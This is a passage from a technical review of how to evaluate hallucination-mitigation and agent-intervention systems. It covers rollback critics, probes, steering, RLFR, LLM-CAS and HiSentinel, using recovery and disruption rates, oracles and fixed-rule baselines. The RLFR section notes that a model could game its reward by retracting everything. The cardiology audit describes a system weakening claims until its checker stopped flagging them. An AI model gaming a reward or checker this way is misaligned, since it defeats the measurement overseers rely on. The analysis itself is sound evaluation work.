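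The researchers also compared the critic with simpler rules on the same agent and benchmark.

| When the system rolls back | Success |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0% |
| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| When the critic flags, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| When the critic flags, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |

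At the usual threshold, interventions timed by the critic beat equally frequent interventions at random times by two points, well within the noise. Not intervening in early steps worked about as well as using the tuned critic. But that rule isn't safe everywhere, since late rollback on ALFWorld lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8% to 4.3%. Late warnings left it unchanged.

An oracle that intervenes only on tasks that would otherwise fail has a disruption rate of zero, so its gain is $p \cdot r$. On HotPotQA, the gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. For MiniMax-M2.1, perfect flags would replace a loss of about 25 points with this 4-point gain, so better detection could prevent most of the harm even though it couldn't produce a large improvement. Vasudev and colleagues instead present the small gains as evidence that better prediction has little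 to offer.

Another oracle let the agent finish two attempts and picked the better one. It gained 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points on the three agents, according to the paper's table (the range in the text is 11–17). These gains show how much perfect selection could help, but a real system has to choose without knowing the answers. When two attempts disagreed, the critic picked the right one in 7 of 11 tasks with GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 with Qwen-3-8B.

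Random variation between runs also inflates the measured $r$ and $d$, as the best-of-two result illustrates. If both attempts were ordinary runs, the 11-point gain means that about 11 of every 100 tasks failed on the first attempt and succeeded on the second, and about as many did the reverse. Two runs with no intervention could therefore show about 11 "recoveries" and 11 "disruptions", roughly what the first table attributes to the intervention. This variation cancels out of the average change in success. An evaluator can measure it by building the same table from two vanilla runs with different seeds.

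### What a small pilot can predict

Before deploying an intervention, Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates on 50 to 100 tasks. Their 50-task pilot on ALFWorld, with Qwen-3-8B, gave $p = 0.89$, $r = 0.12$ and $d = 0.56$. The threshold is then

$$\frac{0.56}{0.12 + 0.56} = 0.82$$

Since 0.89 is above 0.82, the formula predicts a gain:

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 = 0.045$$

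The formula gives a gain of 4.5 points, close to the pilot's best measured gain of 4.7. But the formula only rearranges the counts that produced the measured gain, so the match isn't evidence for the framework, and testing it requires new tasks.

In the full evaluation, rollback gained 2.1 points with the uncorrected critic and 1.1 with the corrected one. The agent failed 94.2% of the time, more often than in the pilot. At that failure rate, the pilot's $r$ and $d$ would imply a gain of about eight points, which is in the right direction but much too large.

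Small samples probably explain much of the error. The pilot's figures are consistent with three runs of 50 tasks in which the intervention turned nine of 16 total successes into failures, so $d$ could easily be 20 points higher or lower. A pilot on an easy benchmark would have plenty of successes but few failures from which to estimate $r$. A sample this size could reveal the risk of a collapse like MiniMax-M2.1's, but could not confirm a gain of two or three points.

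### Reading a signal without controlling it

Some systems change the model's activations instead of rewriting its text. If a probe can detect a false answer from the activations of certain neurons, changing those activations might seem likely to correct the answer.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, tested this on medical questions with four models and four datasets. Their probes detected hallucinated answers with AUCs of 0.77 to 0.86. They then altered the neurons most associated with hallucination while the models answered held-out questions. One control altered random neurons to show whether the choice of neurons mattered. Another ran the procedure at zero strength to catch any apparent effect not caused by the alteration.

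Altering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95% interval for the difference, from −0.0002 to 0.0096, includes zero. Stronger alterations didn't reliably make answers more correct, and none of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage over the controls. Some of those tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers, too few to detect a modest effect. The experiments also altered only one layer at a time, so they don't rule out control through several layers at once.

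The probes may have detected hallucinations less well than the main AUCs suggest, because those AUCs combine datasets with very different error rates. BioMistral-7B, for example, hallucinated on 61% of questions in one dataset and 4.5% in another, so a probe could score well partly by recognizing which dataset a question came from. PMC-LLaMA-7B's probe scored 0.77 overall but only about 0.6 within each of the two exam datasets. Llama-3.1-8B is a better test of the paper's claim, since its probes scored at least 0.785 within every dataset.

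The direction in a model's activations that best detects an error may be a poor one for correcting it. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, steered a Qwen model along the line between its average activations for true and false answers. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, varied by 5.8 points between the two ends of the range they tested. It was higher at one end than with any of ten random directions, and lower at the other end than with any of them. Steering along the weights of the full probe, which was much better at detection, had little effect.

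This experiment used one model and one dataset, and the paper is inconsistent about which direction leads away from hallucination. By its definition, adding the shift should move the model toward false answers, but in its description of the experiment, adding the shift moves the model away from them. The direction also came from supplied answers, and it detected hallucinations in the model's own text no better than chance (AUC 0.477).

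A probe can detect errors from activations that only correlate with them. Changing those activations may not affect the answer, and even if it makes the model less likely to state a false date, the model still needs to have learned the correct one.

### Where interventions help

Intervention works better when the model can check its own answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, asked five models to review every answer they gave, without a detector or outside information. The table gives rates for Claude Haiku 4.5, calculated from the published results. SAT is a set of logic puzzles, BBEH is a reasoning benchmark and HLE contains expert-level exam questions.

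| Task | Failure rate | Recovery rate | Disruption rate | Threshold for a gain | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 24% | 73% | 0% | 0% | +18.0 |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 65% | 20% | 38% | 66% | −0.5 |
| HLE, multiple choice | 89% | 12% | 77% | 86% | +2.5 |

The logic puzzles are hard to solve, but their solutions are easy to check, so the model corrected most of its errors without changing any right answers to wrong ones. The BBEH result is nearly a tie because the failure rate is almost exactly at the threshold. On HLE, the review changed 77% of the right answers to wrong ones but still produced a small gain, which was not statistically significant. Few answers were lost because the model had few right answers at first, and some of those may have been lucky guesses.

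Outside evidence can serve the same purpose as an easy check. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks claims against medical guidelines and rewrites those it rejects. In an audit of 160 cases, the system cleanly corrected 38 of 59 real hallucinations (64%), but it also rejected 15 correct claims and rewrote them into errors. Of the 76 rejected claims that remained in the final answers, 27 had originally been correct. Scoring only the first drafts would miss the errors introduced by rewriting.

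### Counting repaired and lost claims

For a long answer, $p$ is the share of claims that are false, $r$ is the share of false claims that become true, and $d$ is the share of true claims that become false. To calculate a disruption rate from the cardiology audit, an evaluator would also need to know how many true claims the system left alone.

Both rates depend on the detector and the action. The recovery rate is the detector's recall multiplied by the chance that a rewrite fixes a flagged false claim. The disruption rate is the false-alarm rate multiplied by the chance that a rewrite spoils a flagged true claim.

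In the earlier example, a probe flagged 70 of the 100 false names and dates, and 90 of the 900 true ones. The table shows how the results change with rewriting ability, and then with a less accurate model that gets 300 of the 1,000 wrong.

| False claims before | Chance of fixing a false claim | Chance of spoiling a true claim | Repaired | Spoiled | Net change in true claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
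| 100 | 40% | 20% | 28 | 18 | +10 |
| 100 | 20% | 20% | 14 | 18 | −4 |
| 300 | 20% | 20% | 42 | 14 | +28 |

The detector's recall and false-alarm rate are the same in all three rows. A weaker rewrite turns a gain into a loss, but that same rewrite produces a gain when the model is less accurate.

Claims can also disappear, which the two-by-two table doesn't allow for. Deleting a false claim removes an error but doesn't replace it with a true claim, so plain deletion or truncation has a recovery rate of zero. Deleting a true claim loses information without adding an error. If the system deleted all 160 flagged claims, it would remove 70 false claims and 90 true ones, which is worthwhile only if one false claim does more harm than losing about 1.3 true ones. Evaluators should therefore report five counts: false claims repaired, false claims deleted, true claims spoiled, true claims deleted,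 and new false claims introduced elsewhere in the answer. Later sentences may make different claims after a rewrite, so evaluators must match claims between the two versions by meaning instead of position.

These counts don't include the information lost when a claim is weakened instead of removed. In the cardiology audit, the system kept weakening 11 medically defensible claims until its checker stopped flagging them, because the guidelines it was using didn't support the original wording.

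### What a better action could change

More detailed feedback doesn't always help. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced the generic warning with an explanation written by the agent's own model, Qwen-3-8B's success on HotPotQA rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below the 57.0% without intervention. For MiniMax-M2.1, the explanation lowered success from 36.7% to 24.7%.

A retry may not help either if the model gets no new information between attempts. In a test where models wrote a software fix in one go, Qwen-3-8B succeeded on only 10.0% of tasks without rollback, so there were plenty of errors to repair. With rollback, it succeeded on 7.8%. That is two fewer tasks out of 90, which is too small a difference to distinguish from no effect.

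Retraction is useful for errors the model can't correct, because it only requires detecting that a claim is doubtful. Prasad and colleagues used one probe to reward good corrections and another to reward good retractions. Their model learned to correct claims when it could produce the right answer and retract them when it couldn't.

Systems can also protect text that was already correct. An agent could save its first answer and return it if later attempts run out of steps, which would address the unanswered questions that hurt MiniMax-M2.1. A text generator could keep the original passage unless the rewrite scores clearly better. In the second row of the claims table, halving the chance of spoiling a true claim would turn a net loss of four claims into a gain of five, even if the detector and the model's ability to fix errors stayed the same.

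## How much of a gain belongs to the learned policy?

A learned policy should repair errors when the model can, remove them when it can't, and leave true claims alone. To test whether it does this better than a rule that makes no choices, an evaluator can subtract the score of the best fixed rule, $V_{\text{fixed}}$, from the policy's score, $V_\pi$:

$$\text{added value} = V_\pi - V_{\text{fixed}}$$

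The fixed rules include doing nothing, which is vanilla generation. The evaluator should pick the best fixed rule on validation data and then score it on the test data. Picking it on the test data would favor a rule that scored well there by chance.

The added value doesn't show how much better the policy could have done. Dividing it by the oracle's lead over the same fixed rule gives the share of the available improvement, or headroom, that the policy captures:

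$$\text{share of headroom} = \frac{V_\pi - V_{\text{fixed}}}{V_{\text{oracle}} - V_{\text{fixed}}}$$

The share is 1 for a policy that matches the oracle, 0 for one that matches the fixed rule, and negative for one that does worse. If the oracle barely beats the fixed rule, the denominator (the gap between them) is close to zero and the share can vary widely by chance, so evaluators should also report the policy's difference from the fixed rule in points.

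### An example with 1,000 flags

Suppose a detector flags 1,000 claims, each the last in its own answer, so that no action affects any other claim. Of these, 300 are errors that the model can usually repair, 300 are errors that it usually can't, and 400 are true. A true claim in the final answer scores +1, a false one −1, and a missing one 0. The last three columns give the expected score per claim for each action.

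| Flagged claims | Number | Chance that backtracking gives a true claim | Continue | Truncate | Backtrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable errors | 300 | 0.7 | −1 | 0 | +0.4 |
| Unrepairable errors | 300 | 0.1 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |
| False alarms | 400 | 0.9 | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |

Taking no action scores −200, always truncating scores 0 and always backtracking scores 200. An oracle given each claim's group would score 520 by backtracking on the repairable errors, truncating at the unrepairable ones and continuing at the false alarms.

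Now suppose a learned policy makes these choices.

| Flagged claims | Continue | Truncate | Backtrack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairable errors | 60 | 40 | 200 | 20 |
| Unrepairable errors | 40 | 160 | 100 | −120 |
| False alarms | 300 | 0 | 100 | 380 |
| Total | 400 | 200 | 400 | 280 |

The learned policy gains 480 points over no action, but always-backtrack gains 400 of them without any learning. The policy therefore adds 80 points, or 25% of the 320-point headroom.

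The policy's matched random baseline continues at 40% of flags, truncates at 20% and backtracks at 40%, and it scores 0. The policy's 280-point lead over this baseline shows that it matches actions to claims fairly well. But 200 of those points only bring it level with always-backtrack, because backtracking is the better fixed action and the policy uses it at fewer than half of its flags.

Even with 1,000 flags, these figures are imprecise. If both methods use the same random draws when they backtrack on the same claim, the added value has a margin of error of about 44 points, so the share of headroom could be from 11% to 39%. With 250 flags, the expected added value would be 20 points with a margin of 22, so the evaluator couldn't rule out zero.

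The share also depends on what information the oracle has. An oracle given the outcome of each retry in advance would score 640, because it would never backtrack into a false claim. Measured against that oracle, the same policy would capture only 18% of the headroom.

### Changing the penalty

The next table scores the same choices with higher penalties for a false claim, using the pricing rule described earlier.

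| Penalty | No action | Always-truncate | Always-backtrack | Matched random | Policy | Oracle | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −200 | 0 | 200 | 0 | 280 | 520 | 25% |
| 1.5 | −500 | 0 | 0 | −200 | 150 | 475 | 32% |
| 3 | −1,400 | 0 | −600 | −800 | −240 | 400 | −60% |

At a penalty of 3, the policy scores 240 points below always-truncate, although its lead over the matched random baseline has doubled to 560. All of the loss comes from backtracking, because the 400 claims the policy leaves alone contribute zero to its score. Truncating wherever it backtracked would have raised its score to 0.

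This policy beats every fixed rule only when the penalty is between about 0.4 and 2.1. Outside that range, an evaluator would have to retrain the policy for the new penalty before concluding that learning can't help.

### When retries cost something

In this example, always-backtrack needs 1,000 retries, the policy needs 400, and always-truncate needs none. Comparing the policy with always-backtrack on score alone leaves out the 600 retries the policy avoids.

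A rule that backtracks at a random 40% of flags and truncates at the rest uses 400 retries, the same number as the learned policy, and scores 80. The policy scores 200 points higher.

Comparing against mixtures can also reveal a bad policy that comparing against the fixed rules alone would miss. Suppose another policy scores 60 with 400 retries. It scores higher than always-truncate and uses fewer retries than always-backtrack, so neither fixed rule is better on both measures. But the random mixture scores 80 with the same number of retries, so this policy chooses between actions worse than the mixture does at random.

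On a plot of score against number of retries, a policy therefore has to beat the line connecting the fixed rules as well as the rules themselves. The same applies if the system is limited to, say, 400 retries. Always-backtrack then isn't an option, and the best rule without learning is the mixture. The mixture differs from the matched random baseline, which would also copy the policy's 400 decisions to continue and score 0.

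### How RLFR learns to intervene

RLFR (reinforcement learning from feature rewards), from the interpretability company Goodfire, is one of the few systems whose published results allow part of this analysis. Prasad and colleagues trained it from Gemma-3-12B-IT, with four probes that read the original model's hidden states.

The probes' training data came from about 21,000 prompts that call for long, detailed answers. The model answered each prompt four times. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted the checkable claims, about 65 per answer, and checked each one twice by web search. If the two checks disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Of about five million claims, 65% were supported, 23% were unsupported and 12% were undecided.

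Two probes were trained on these labels. The localization probe finds the tokens that make up each claim, and the classification probe estimates how likely the claim is to be false.

For the other two probes, the researchers told the untrained model that a grader had flagged a claim in a student's answer. The model had to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct the claim, then write a short continuation that did so. Of 1.14 million unsupported claims, it chose to correct 47.7%, maintain 39.5% and retract 12.8%. Only 14.7% of the graded corrections fixed the error, while 69.4% of the graded retractions withdrew the right thing. The untrained model therefore rarely chose retraction, the action that worked best for it, though retraction might succeed less often on the claims it chose to correct or maintain. The researchers used Gemini's grades as labels to train a correction probe and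 a retraction probe, which estimate whether each kind of intervention has worked.

During reinforcement learning, the first two probes flag claims in the model's answers, and the system samples 32 interventions for each flagged claim. Each intervention gets a reward:

- An illegible, badly formatted or overlong intervention gets −0.2.
- An intervention gets 0 if it is vague, mentions the grading setup, or does something other than the action it announced.
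- Any other correction gets the correction probe's estimate of success, kept between 0.1 and 0.95, with a lower cap of 0.65 if it isn't specific enough.
- Any other retraction gets the retraction probe's estimate minus an adjustable penalty, and the result is multiplied by 0.65.

Retracting is easier than correcting, so without the adjustable penalty the model could earn most of its reward by retracting everything. The penalty rises when retractions exceed 40% of valid interventions and falls when they are below 40%. The researchers therefore chose the target mix of actions, and the model learned which action to apply to each claim.

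The training algorithm compares each intervention's reward with the average for the same claim and makes those above the average more likely. The probes read a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can't raise its reward by changing its hidden states. Training ran for 360 steps. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the rewards for the first 300 steps cost $3,818 in computing, and that having Gemini check every intervention would have cost at least $344,064. In an earlier attempt, they used the model's own written grades as the reward, and the model hallucinated more.

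Maintaining a claim earns no positive reward, even if the claim is true. The original model sometimes left wrongly flagged claims alone, but the trained model almost never did. In practice, the learned policy has only two actions, and it almost always intervenes when the detector flags a claim.

### Where the 58% comes from

The original model made 17.5 false claims per answer. The trained model made 15.8 with no interventions in its text and 9.6 with them. The interventions then resolved about 3.1 of these but made 0.9 true claims false, leaving 7.4. These three reductions are the 10, 35 and 13 percentage points mentioned earlier.

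The table applies the same calculation to the other versions. "Base + Monitor" is the original model with the same probes and its own interventions left in the text. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate graded examples of corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning column gives published percentages from a single run. The other figures come from the paper's formulas and full results, so rounding makes some totals differ slightly.

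| Source of the reduction (percentage points) | Base + Monitor | Supervised fine-tuning | RLFR, interventions kept out of the text | RLFR, one candidate per flag | RLFR, 32 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer errors without intervention | 0 | −1.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Effect of interventions on later text | 25.9 | 32.9 | 0 | 34.7 | 35.4 |
| Claims resolved, minus claims spoiled | 5.4 | 7.8 | 21.3 | 11.8 | 12.5 |
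| Total | 31.3 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 56.6 | 58.0 |

(The paper gives the first figure for fine-tuning as −0.01%, but its other figures add up only if the value is about −1.3%. In a summary on Goodfire's website, Prasad and colleagues put the effect of in-text interventions on the original model at 24.9 points, one point below the table.)

Base + Monitor uses the same detector and list of actions as RLFR, so its 31.3% reduction measures their effect without reinforcement learning. Base + Monitor used one candidate per flag, so it should be compared with RLFR at the same setting. In that comparison, reinforcement learning added 25.3 points. About 10 of these came from fewer errors without intervention, nine from a stronger effect on later text, and six from better handling of flagged claims.

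Those 25 points still don't measure the value of choosing between actions. The untrained model chose from the same list, and training also improved how well the model carried out each action. An evaluator could separate the effect of better choices from that of better execution by running the trained model with retraction at every flag, with correction at every flag, and with a random choice in the same proportions. The paper's results include none of these configurations.

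The results from early in training approximate an always-retract baseline, because about 95% of the model's successful interventions at step 60 were retractions. The table compares step 60 with later steps, using one candidate per flag and keeping interventions out of the text.

| Training step | Flagged errors fixed | Flagged errors properly retracted | Total resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.1% |
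| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 52.9% |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 30.8% |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 52.2% |

The measure behind the 58% figure counts a retraction and a correction equally. On that measure, the final model handled flagged errors no better than the model that almost always retracted. The rise and fall in retractions probably came from the adjustable penalty, which started at zero and then pushed the model toward corrections.

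But a correction gives the reader more information than a retraction. If resolving an error by retraction gains one point (from −1 to 0) and fixing it gains two (from −1 to +1), the model gained 0.56 points per flagged error at step 60 and 0.69 at step 360. Part of that 0.13-point improvement must come from writing better corrections, so the gain from choosing well is probably smaller.

The effect on later text, the largest component, also needs its own control. The interventions might help because they are accurate, or because any expression of doubt makes the model more cautious. Inserting a stock sentence such as "I'm not certain about that last detail" at every flag would test the second explanation, and inserting it after random claims would show whether the detector matters.

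### Comparisons for other learned controllers

*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares a learned controller with fixed and random actions. The controller temporarily changes a model's activations. One part chooses a group of neurons, and a second chooses the strength and type of change, such as adding noise or scaling the activations. Two of the competing methods, CAA and ITI, add the same precomputed adjustment for every input.

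The table gives accuracy for Llama-2-7B-Chat on four multiple-choice tests: choosing a story's ending, judging sentiment, answering yes/no questions about a passage, and working out what a pronoun refers to.

| Method | StoryCloze | SST-2 | BoolQ | Winogrande | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 65.06 | 88.63 | 70.52 | 50.91 | 68.78 |
| ITI, fixed | 68.50 | 91.38 | 74.10 | 52.80 | 71.70 |
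| CAA, fixed | 74.65 | 91.16 | 74.98 | 52.64 | 73.36 |
| LLM-CAS | 76.04 | 91.30 | 74.47 | 52.90 | 73.68 |
| LLM-CAS with random actions | 66.87 | 82.45 | 64.32 | 49.15 | 65.70 |

LLM-CAS gained 4.9 points over no intervention, while CAA gained 4.6 with a fixed adjustment, so the learned controller added only 0.3 points on average. That difference comes from StoryCloze. CAA did better on BoolQ, the test closest to checking facts.

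LLM-CAS beat random actions by eight points, which Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence for the learned policy. But random actions scored three points below no intervention, and this weak baseline makes the controller look much stronger. The controller may have learned only to avoid the most damaging changes. A better test would compare it with applying its most common action to every input. CAA can't serve as that baseline because it applies a different kind of change from any on the controller's list.

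Removing the policy and the neuron-selection method separately led to losses of 8.0 and 4.8 points, or 12.8 in total. Removing both together led to a loss of 10.3 points, which contradicts their claim that the combined loss is larger than the sum of the separate ones.

The case for LLM-CAS is stronger on open-ended questions from TruthfulQA. It scored 70.8 on the product of truthfulness and informativeness, compared with 66.5 for no intervention and 60.0 for CAA. Doing nothing is the best fixed rule here, so the controller adds 4.3 points. Informativeness fell from 99.5% to 94.2%, so part of the gain in truthfulness may come from saying less.

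Evidence from coding agents is more encouraging but even less specific about the choice of action. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes HiSentinel, a small model that inspects each step before a coding agent executes it. It can allow the step, redirect the agent with written feedback, or pause to ask a person for information. HiSentinel learned to imitate the judgments of a larger "teacher" model. The teacher learned from records that included what happened after each step, but HiSentinel used only the information available before the step ran.

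On 50 software tasks, HiSentinel raised the number solved by one agent from 15 to 22. The agent solved eight tasks that it had failed without HiSentinel and failed one that it had solved. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Random variation remains a concern, because storing and reusing intermediate calculations should barely change the model's decisions, yet it reduced the number solved from 22 to 18. Zhao and colleagues found that it changed 13 of 896 decisions on identical inputs.

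HiSentinel's closest comparison to a fixed rule is SWE-PRM, which gives an agent feedback every five steps. With the same small base model, SWE-PRM intervened 284 times and the agent solved ten tasks, fewer than with no intervention. HiSentinel intervened 242 times, so frequency alone doesn't explain its advantage. But the two systems also wrote different feedback, and HiSentinel was trained specifically to write it, which may matter more than when the feedback arrives. Sending HiSentinel's feedback at random steps would separate the effect of its content from the effect of its timing.

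A second test removed important details from 100 task descriptions and let the system ask for them. The number of tasks solved rose from 23 to 33. An agent that always asked one question at the start might get much of the same benefit, so this test needs such an agent as a baseline.

### When a policy stops choosing

A policy may collapse into a single action during training, in which case it does no better than the best fixed rule. *Policy-Guided Stepwise Action Planning for Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem with systems that plan a model's reasoning one action at a time. These planners tend to fall into loops or fixed patterns, and they often fail to beat standard generation.

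Zhou and colleagues' planner, PG-HAP, uses a mask to block redundant transitions between actions and an extra reward to encourage varied sequences. They report better accuracy than strong baselines on mathematical and commonsense reasoning.

These safeguards make a random control more important, because they produce varied actions even if the planner hasn't learned when each action helps. The control should draw random sequences that obey the same mask and use each action as often as the planner does. If the control performs as well as the planner, the benefit comes from variety or from the mask.

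Collapse isn't always a failure of training. In the example with 1,000 flags, a policy that collapsed into truncation would beat the original policy at a penalty of 3. Evaluators should therefore report how often a policy takes each action, separately for true and false claims, and how its score compares with those of the fixed rules. For RLFR, this breakdown shows that the policy had stopped maintaining claims, which the overall reduction in hallucinations would not show.

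### How far simple rules can go

A simple rule can vary its action with the detector's score. For example, it could continue when the score is low, backtrack when it is moderate and truncate when it is high. This rule needs only two thresholds, which an evaluator can tune on validation data.

Research on retrieval suggests that simple rules can perform about as well as more specialized methods. An adaptive retrieval system decides, for each question, whether to look up documents or answer without them. *Adaptive Retrieval Without Self-Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 established measures of the model's uncertainty with eight recent methods designed for this decision. The established measures gave comparable accuracy with less computation and were better at identifying which questions the model could answer without retrieval.

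A method's ability to recognize what the model knew didn't reliably predict the quality of the answers. On unfamiliar data, this ability fell significantly, but answer quality barely changed. A controller can therefore become much better at judging the model's knowledge without improving the answers, which is a reason to compare controllers by their final results.

The detector inside a policy may not need to be complicated either. Lee and colleagues tested a linear probe on three models and three datasets. With a penalty on large weights, the probe had an average AUC of 0.952 and matched or beat 12 more elaborate designs. Without the penalty, its AUC was 0.928, so the penalty helped more than a complex architecture did. Averaging probes from five layers raised the AUC only to 0.954.

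Small differences in AUC can still matter. The default middle layer had an AUC of 0.941, and the researchers estimate that the five-layer version would produce 15–20% fewer false alarms if both caught 90% of hallucinations. However, these tests used supplied answers, which have the drawbacks described earlier.

In the example with 1,000 flags, a rule that perfectly distinguished true claims from false ones would continue at the 400 false alarms and truncate at the rest, scoring 400. That is 200 points above always-backtrack and 120 above the learned policy. Also knowing which errors the model can repair would add another 120 points, bringing the score to its maximum of 520. In this case, improving the detector would be worth more than improving the choice between truncating and backtracking.

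Another simple rule is to backtrack once and truncate if the detector flags the new claim too. If the detector flags 70% of false retries and 10% of true ones, this rule would score 420, well above the learned policy's 280, because it removes many of the failed repairs. But if the detector repeated its mistakes and flagged every true retry in the false-alarm group, the rule would score only 96. An evaluator can check which case is closer to the truth by backtracking on a sample of false alarms and counting how many true retries the detector flags.

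## How should gains and costs be reported together?

A test of a mitigation system measures how many claims are true, how many are false, how well the text reads and how long the user waits. Combining these results into a single score makes systems easy to rank but can hide which of them changed.

Huang gives two examples from published tests on TruthfulQA. With a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model, DoLa raised the combined score, the share of answers that were both true and informative, from 31.7% to 49.1%. The score rose because the share of informative answers went from 69.0% to 92.4%, even though the share of true answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. On a smaller LLaMA model, ITI raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, but the model became worse at predicting ordinary web text, which the score doesn't measure. Its cross-entropy on that text rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which corresponds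 to a rise in perplexity from about 8.7 to 11.1.

### A model results table

The example with 1,000 flagged claims shows what a fuller report could look like. In the table, the expected counts stand in for measured results, and each backtrack is assumed to regenerate 30 tokens.

| System | True claims | False claims | Missing claims | Regenerated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 400 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
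| Always-truncate | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Always-backtrack | 600 | 400 | 0 | 30,000 |
| Matched random | 400 | 400 | 200 | 12,000 |
| Learned policy | 540 | 260 | 200 | 12,000 |
| Oracle | 610 | 90 | 300 | 9,000 |

A careful author might describe these results as follows:

With no action, 400 of the 1,000 flagged claims were true and 600 were false. The best fixed rule, always-backtrack, left 600 true and 400 false. The learned policy left 540 true and 260 false, and removed the other 200. Compared with always-backtrack, the policy left 140 fewer false claims and regenerated 18,000 fewer tokens, but it left 60 fewer true claims. It left more true claims and fewer false ones than the matched random baseline, using the same number of tokens. Always-truncate is preferable if one false claim does more harm than losing about two true ones.

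Reporting only that the policy "reduces hallucinations by 57%" would be accurate, since false claims fall from 600 to 260, but it would leave out the 200 missing claims and the comparison with always-backtrack. Among the claims that remain in the text, the error rate falls from 60% to 32.5%, a relative reduction of 46% and an absolute reduction of 27.5 percentage points. If the same answers also contained 600 false claims that the detector missed, the total number of false claims would fall from 1,200 to 860, or by only 28%.

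Relative reductions can also make small changes look large. Cutting an error rate from 2% to 1% and cutting it from 40% to 20% are both 50% reductions, but the first prevents 10 errors per 1,000 claims and the second prevents 200. Reports should give the counts before and after mitigation and say what was counted, so that readers can work out both the relative and the absolute reduction.

### Curves over thresholds

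Every blended score assigns a weight to each cost. With equal weights for true and false claims, the policy scores 280 and always-truncate scores 0. If the score also included a penalty for regenerated tokens, always-truncate would overtake the policy once the penalty for 43 tokens exceeded the weight of one true claim. Readers who see only the final score can't recalculate it with their own weights.

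A Pareto frontier compares systems without deciding how much each measure should count. It consists of the systems that no other system dominates, where one system dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. Leaving out the oracle, the only system in the table that is off the frontier is the matched random baseline, which the learned policy dominates. Always-backtrack is on the frontier because it keeps the most true claims. Being on the frontier doesn't make a system good, however. The no-action baseline has the most false claims, but it is on the frontier because it keeps 400 true claims without regenerating anything.

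Each row of the table shows a system at one detection threshold. Running each system at several thresholds produces a curve, for example of true claims kept against false claims made. If the policy's curve is better than the fixed rules' curves over the whole range, the policy is the better choice on those two measures, however they are weighted. If the curves cross, the report should include the crossing points. Token use needs a third axis or a separate plot.

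Keeping only the best points from the test data can make a frontier misleading because it favors lucky results, as does picking the best fixed rule on test data. The evaluator should therefore choose the thresholds on validation data and plot the test results for all of them.

Adding more measures also puts more systems on the frontier. Hussain and Kantarcioglu plot a frontier for their hallucination detectors. Of the six detectors in the earlier timing table, only DRIFT-logp and SAPLMA are on the frontier for time and AUC. Including memory adds LT-SVD, which is the slowest and least accurate of the six but needs only 1 MB.

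A frontier may also leave the reader without a clear choice. Huang describes a comparison of two systems that edit a draft using the same retrieved evidence. On one set of questions, EFEC raised the score for support from sources by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intended meaning in only 16.0% of cases. RARR raised the support score by 8.0 points and fully preserved the meaning in 90.0%. Both systems are on the frontier, but an evaluator who had required beforehand that at least 80% of drafts keep their meaning would choose RARR.

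### A gain within fixed limits

A non-inferiority test applies such a limit while allowing for uncertainty. Before the test, the evaluator fixes a margin $\varepsilon$, the largest loss that would be acceptable. If $\Delta$ is the system's score minus the baseline's, and higher scores are better, the system passes when the lower end of the confidence interval for $\Delta$ is above the margin:

$$L(\Delta) > -\varepsilon$$

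Non-inferiority testing is common in medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) cites a trial that tested lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin in children with pneumonia. The measured difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. This was within the 8-point margin, so the reduced treatment qualified as non-inferior.

For hallucination mitigation, the full claim could be that a system makes fewer false claims than the baseline, raises the share of answers with a fluency fault by at most two percentage points, and adds at most half a second to the average answer. At 25 milliseconds per token, and ignoring the detector's time, the learned policy in the table adds 0.3 seconds on average and always-backtrack adds 0.75, so only the learned policy meets the limit on delay.

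Suppose that on 1,000 prompts, 22 answers have a fluency fault only with the system and 14 only without it. The system then raises the fault rate by 0.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 2.0 (1.97 before rounding), so it just passes. The same rates on 250 prompts would give an interval from −1.6 to 3.2, which fails. The increase is not statistically significant in either case, but only the larger test shows that it is small. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) warns against treating a non-significant difference as evidence that two methods are equivalent, since the test may have been too small to detect a difference.

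The conclusion can depend on the margin. In the results table, the policy keeps 6.0 fewer true claims per 100 flags than always-backtrack, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.1 fewer. The policy would pass with a margin of 10 points and fail with a margin of 5, so an author who chose the margin after seeing this result could reach either conclusion. *PRISM* (2026) labels its analysis with a 7-point margin exploratory because a reviewer suggested that margin after the researchers had seen the main results.

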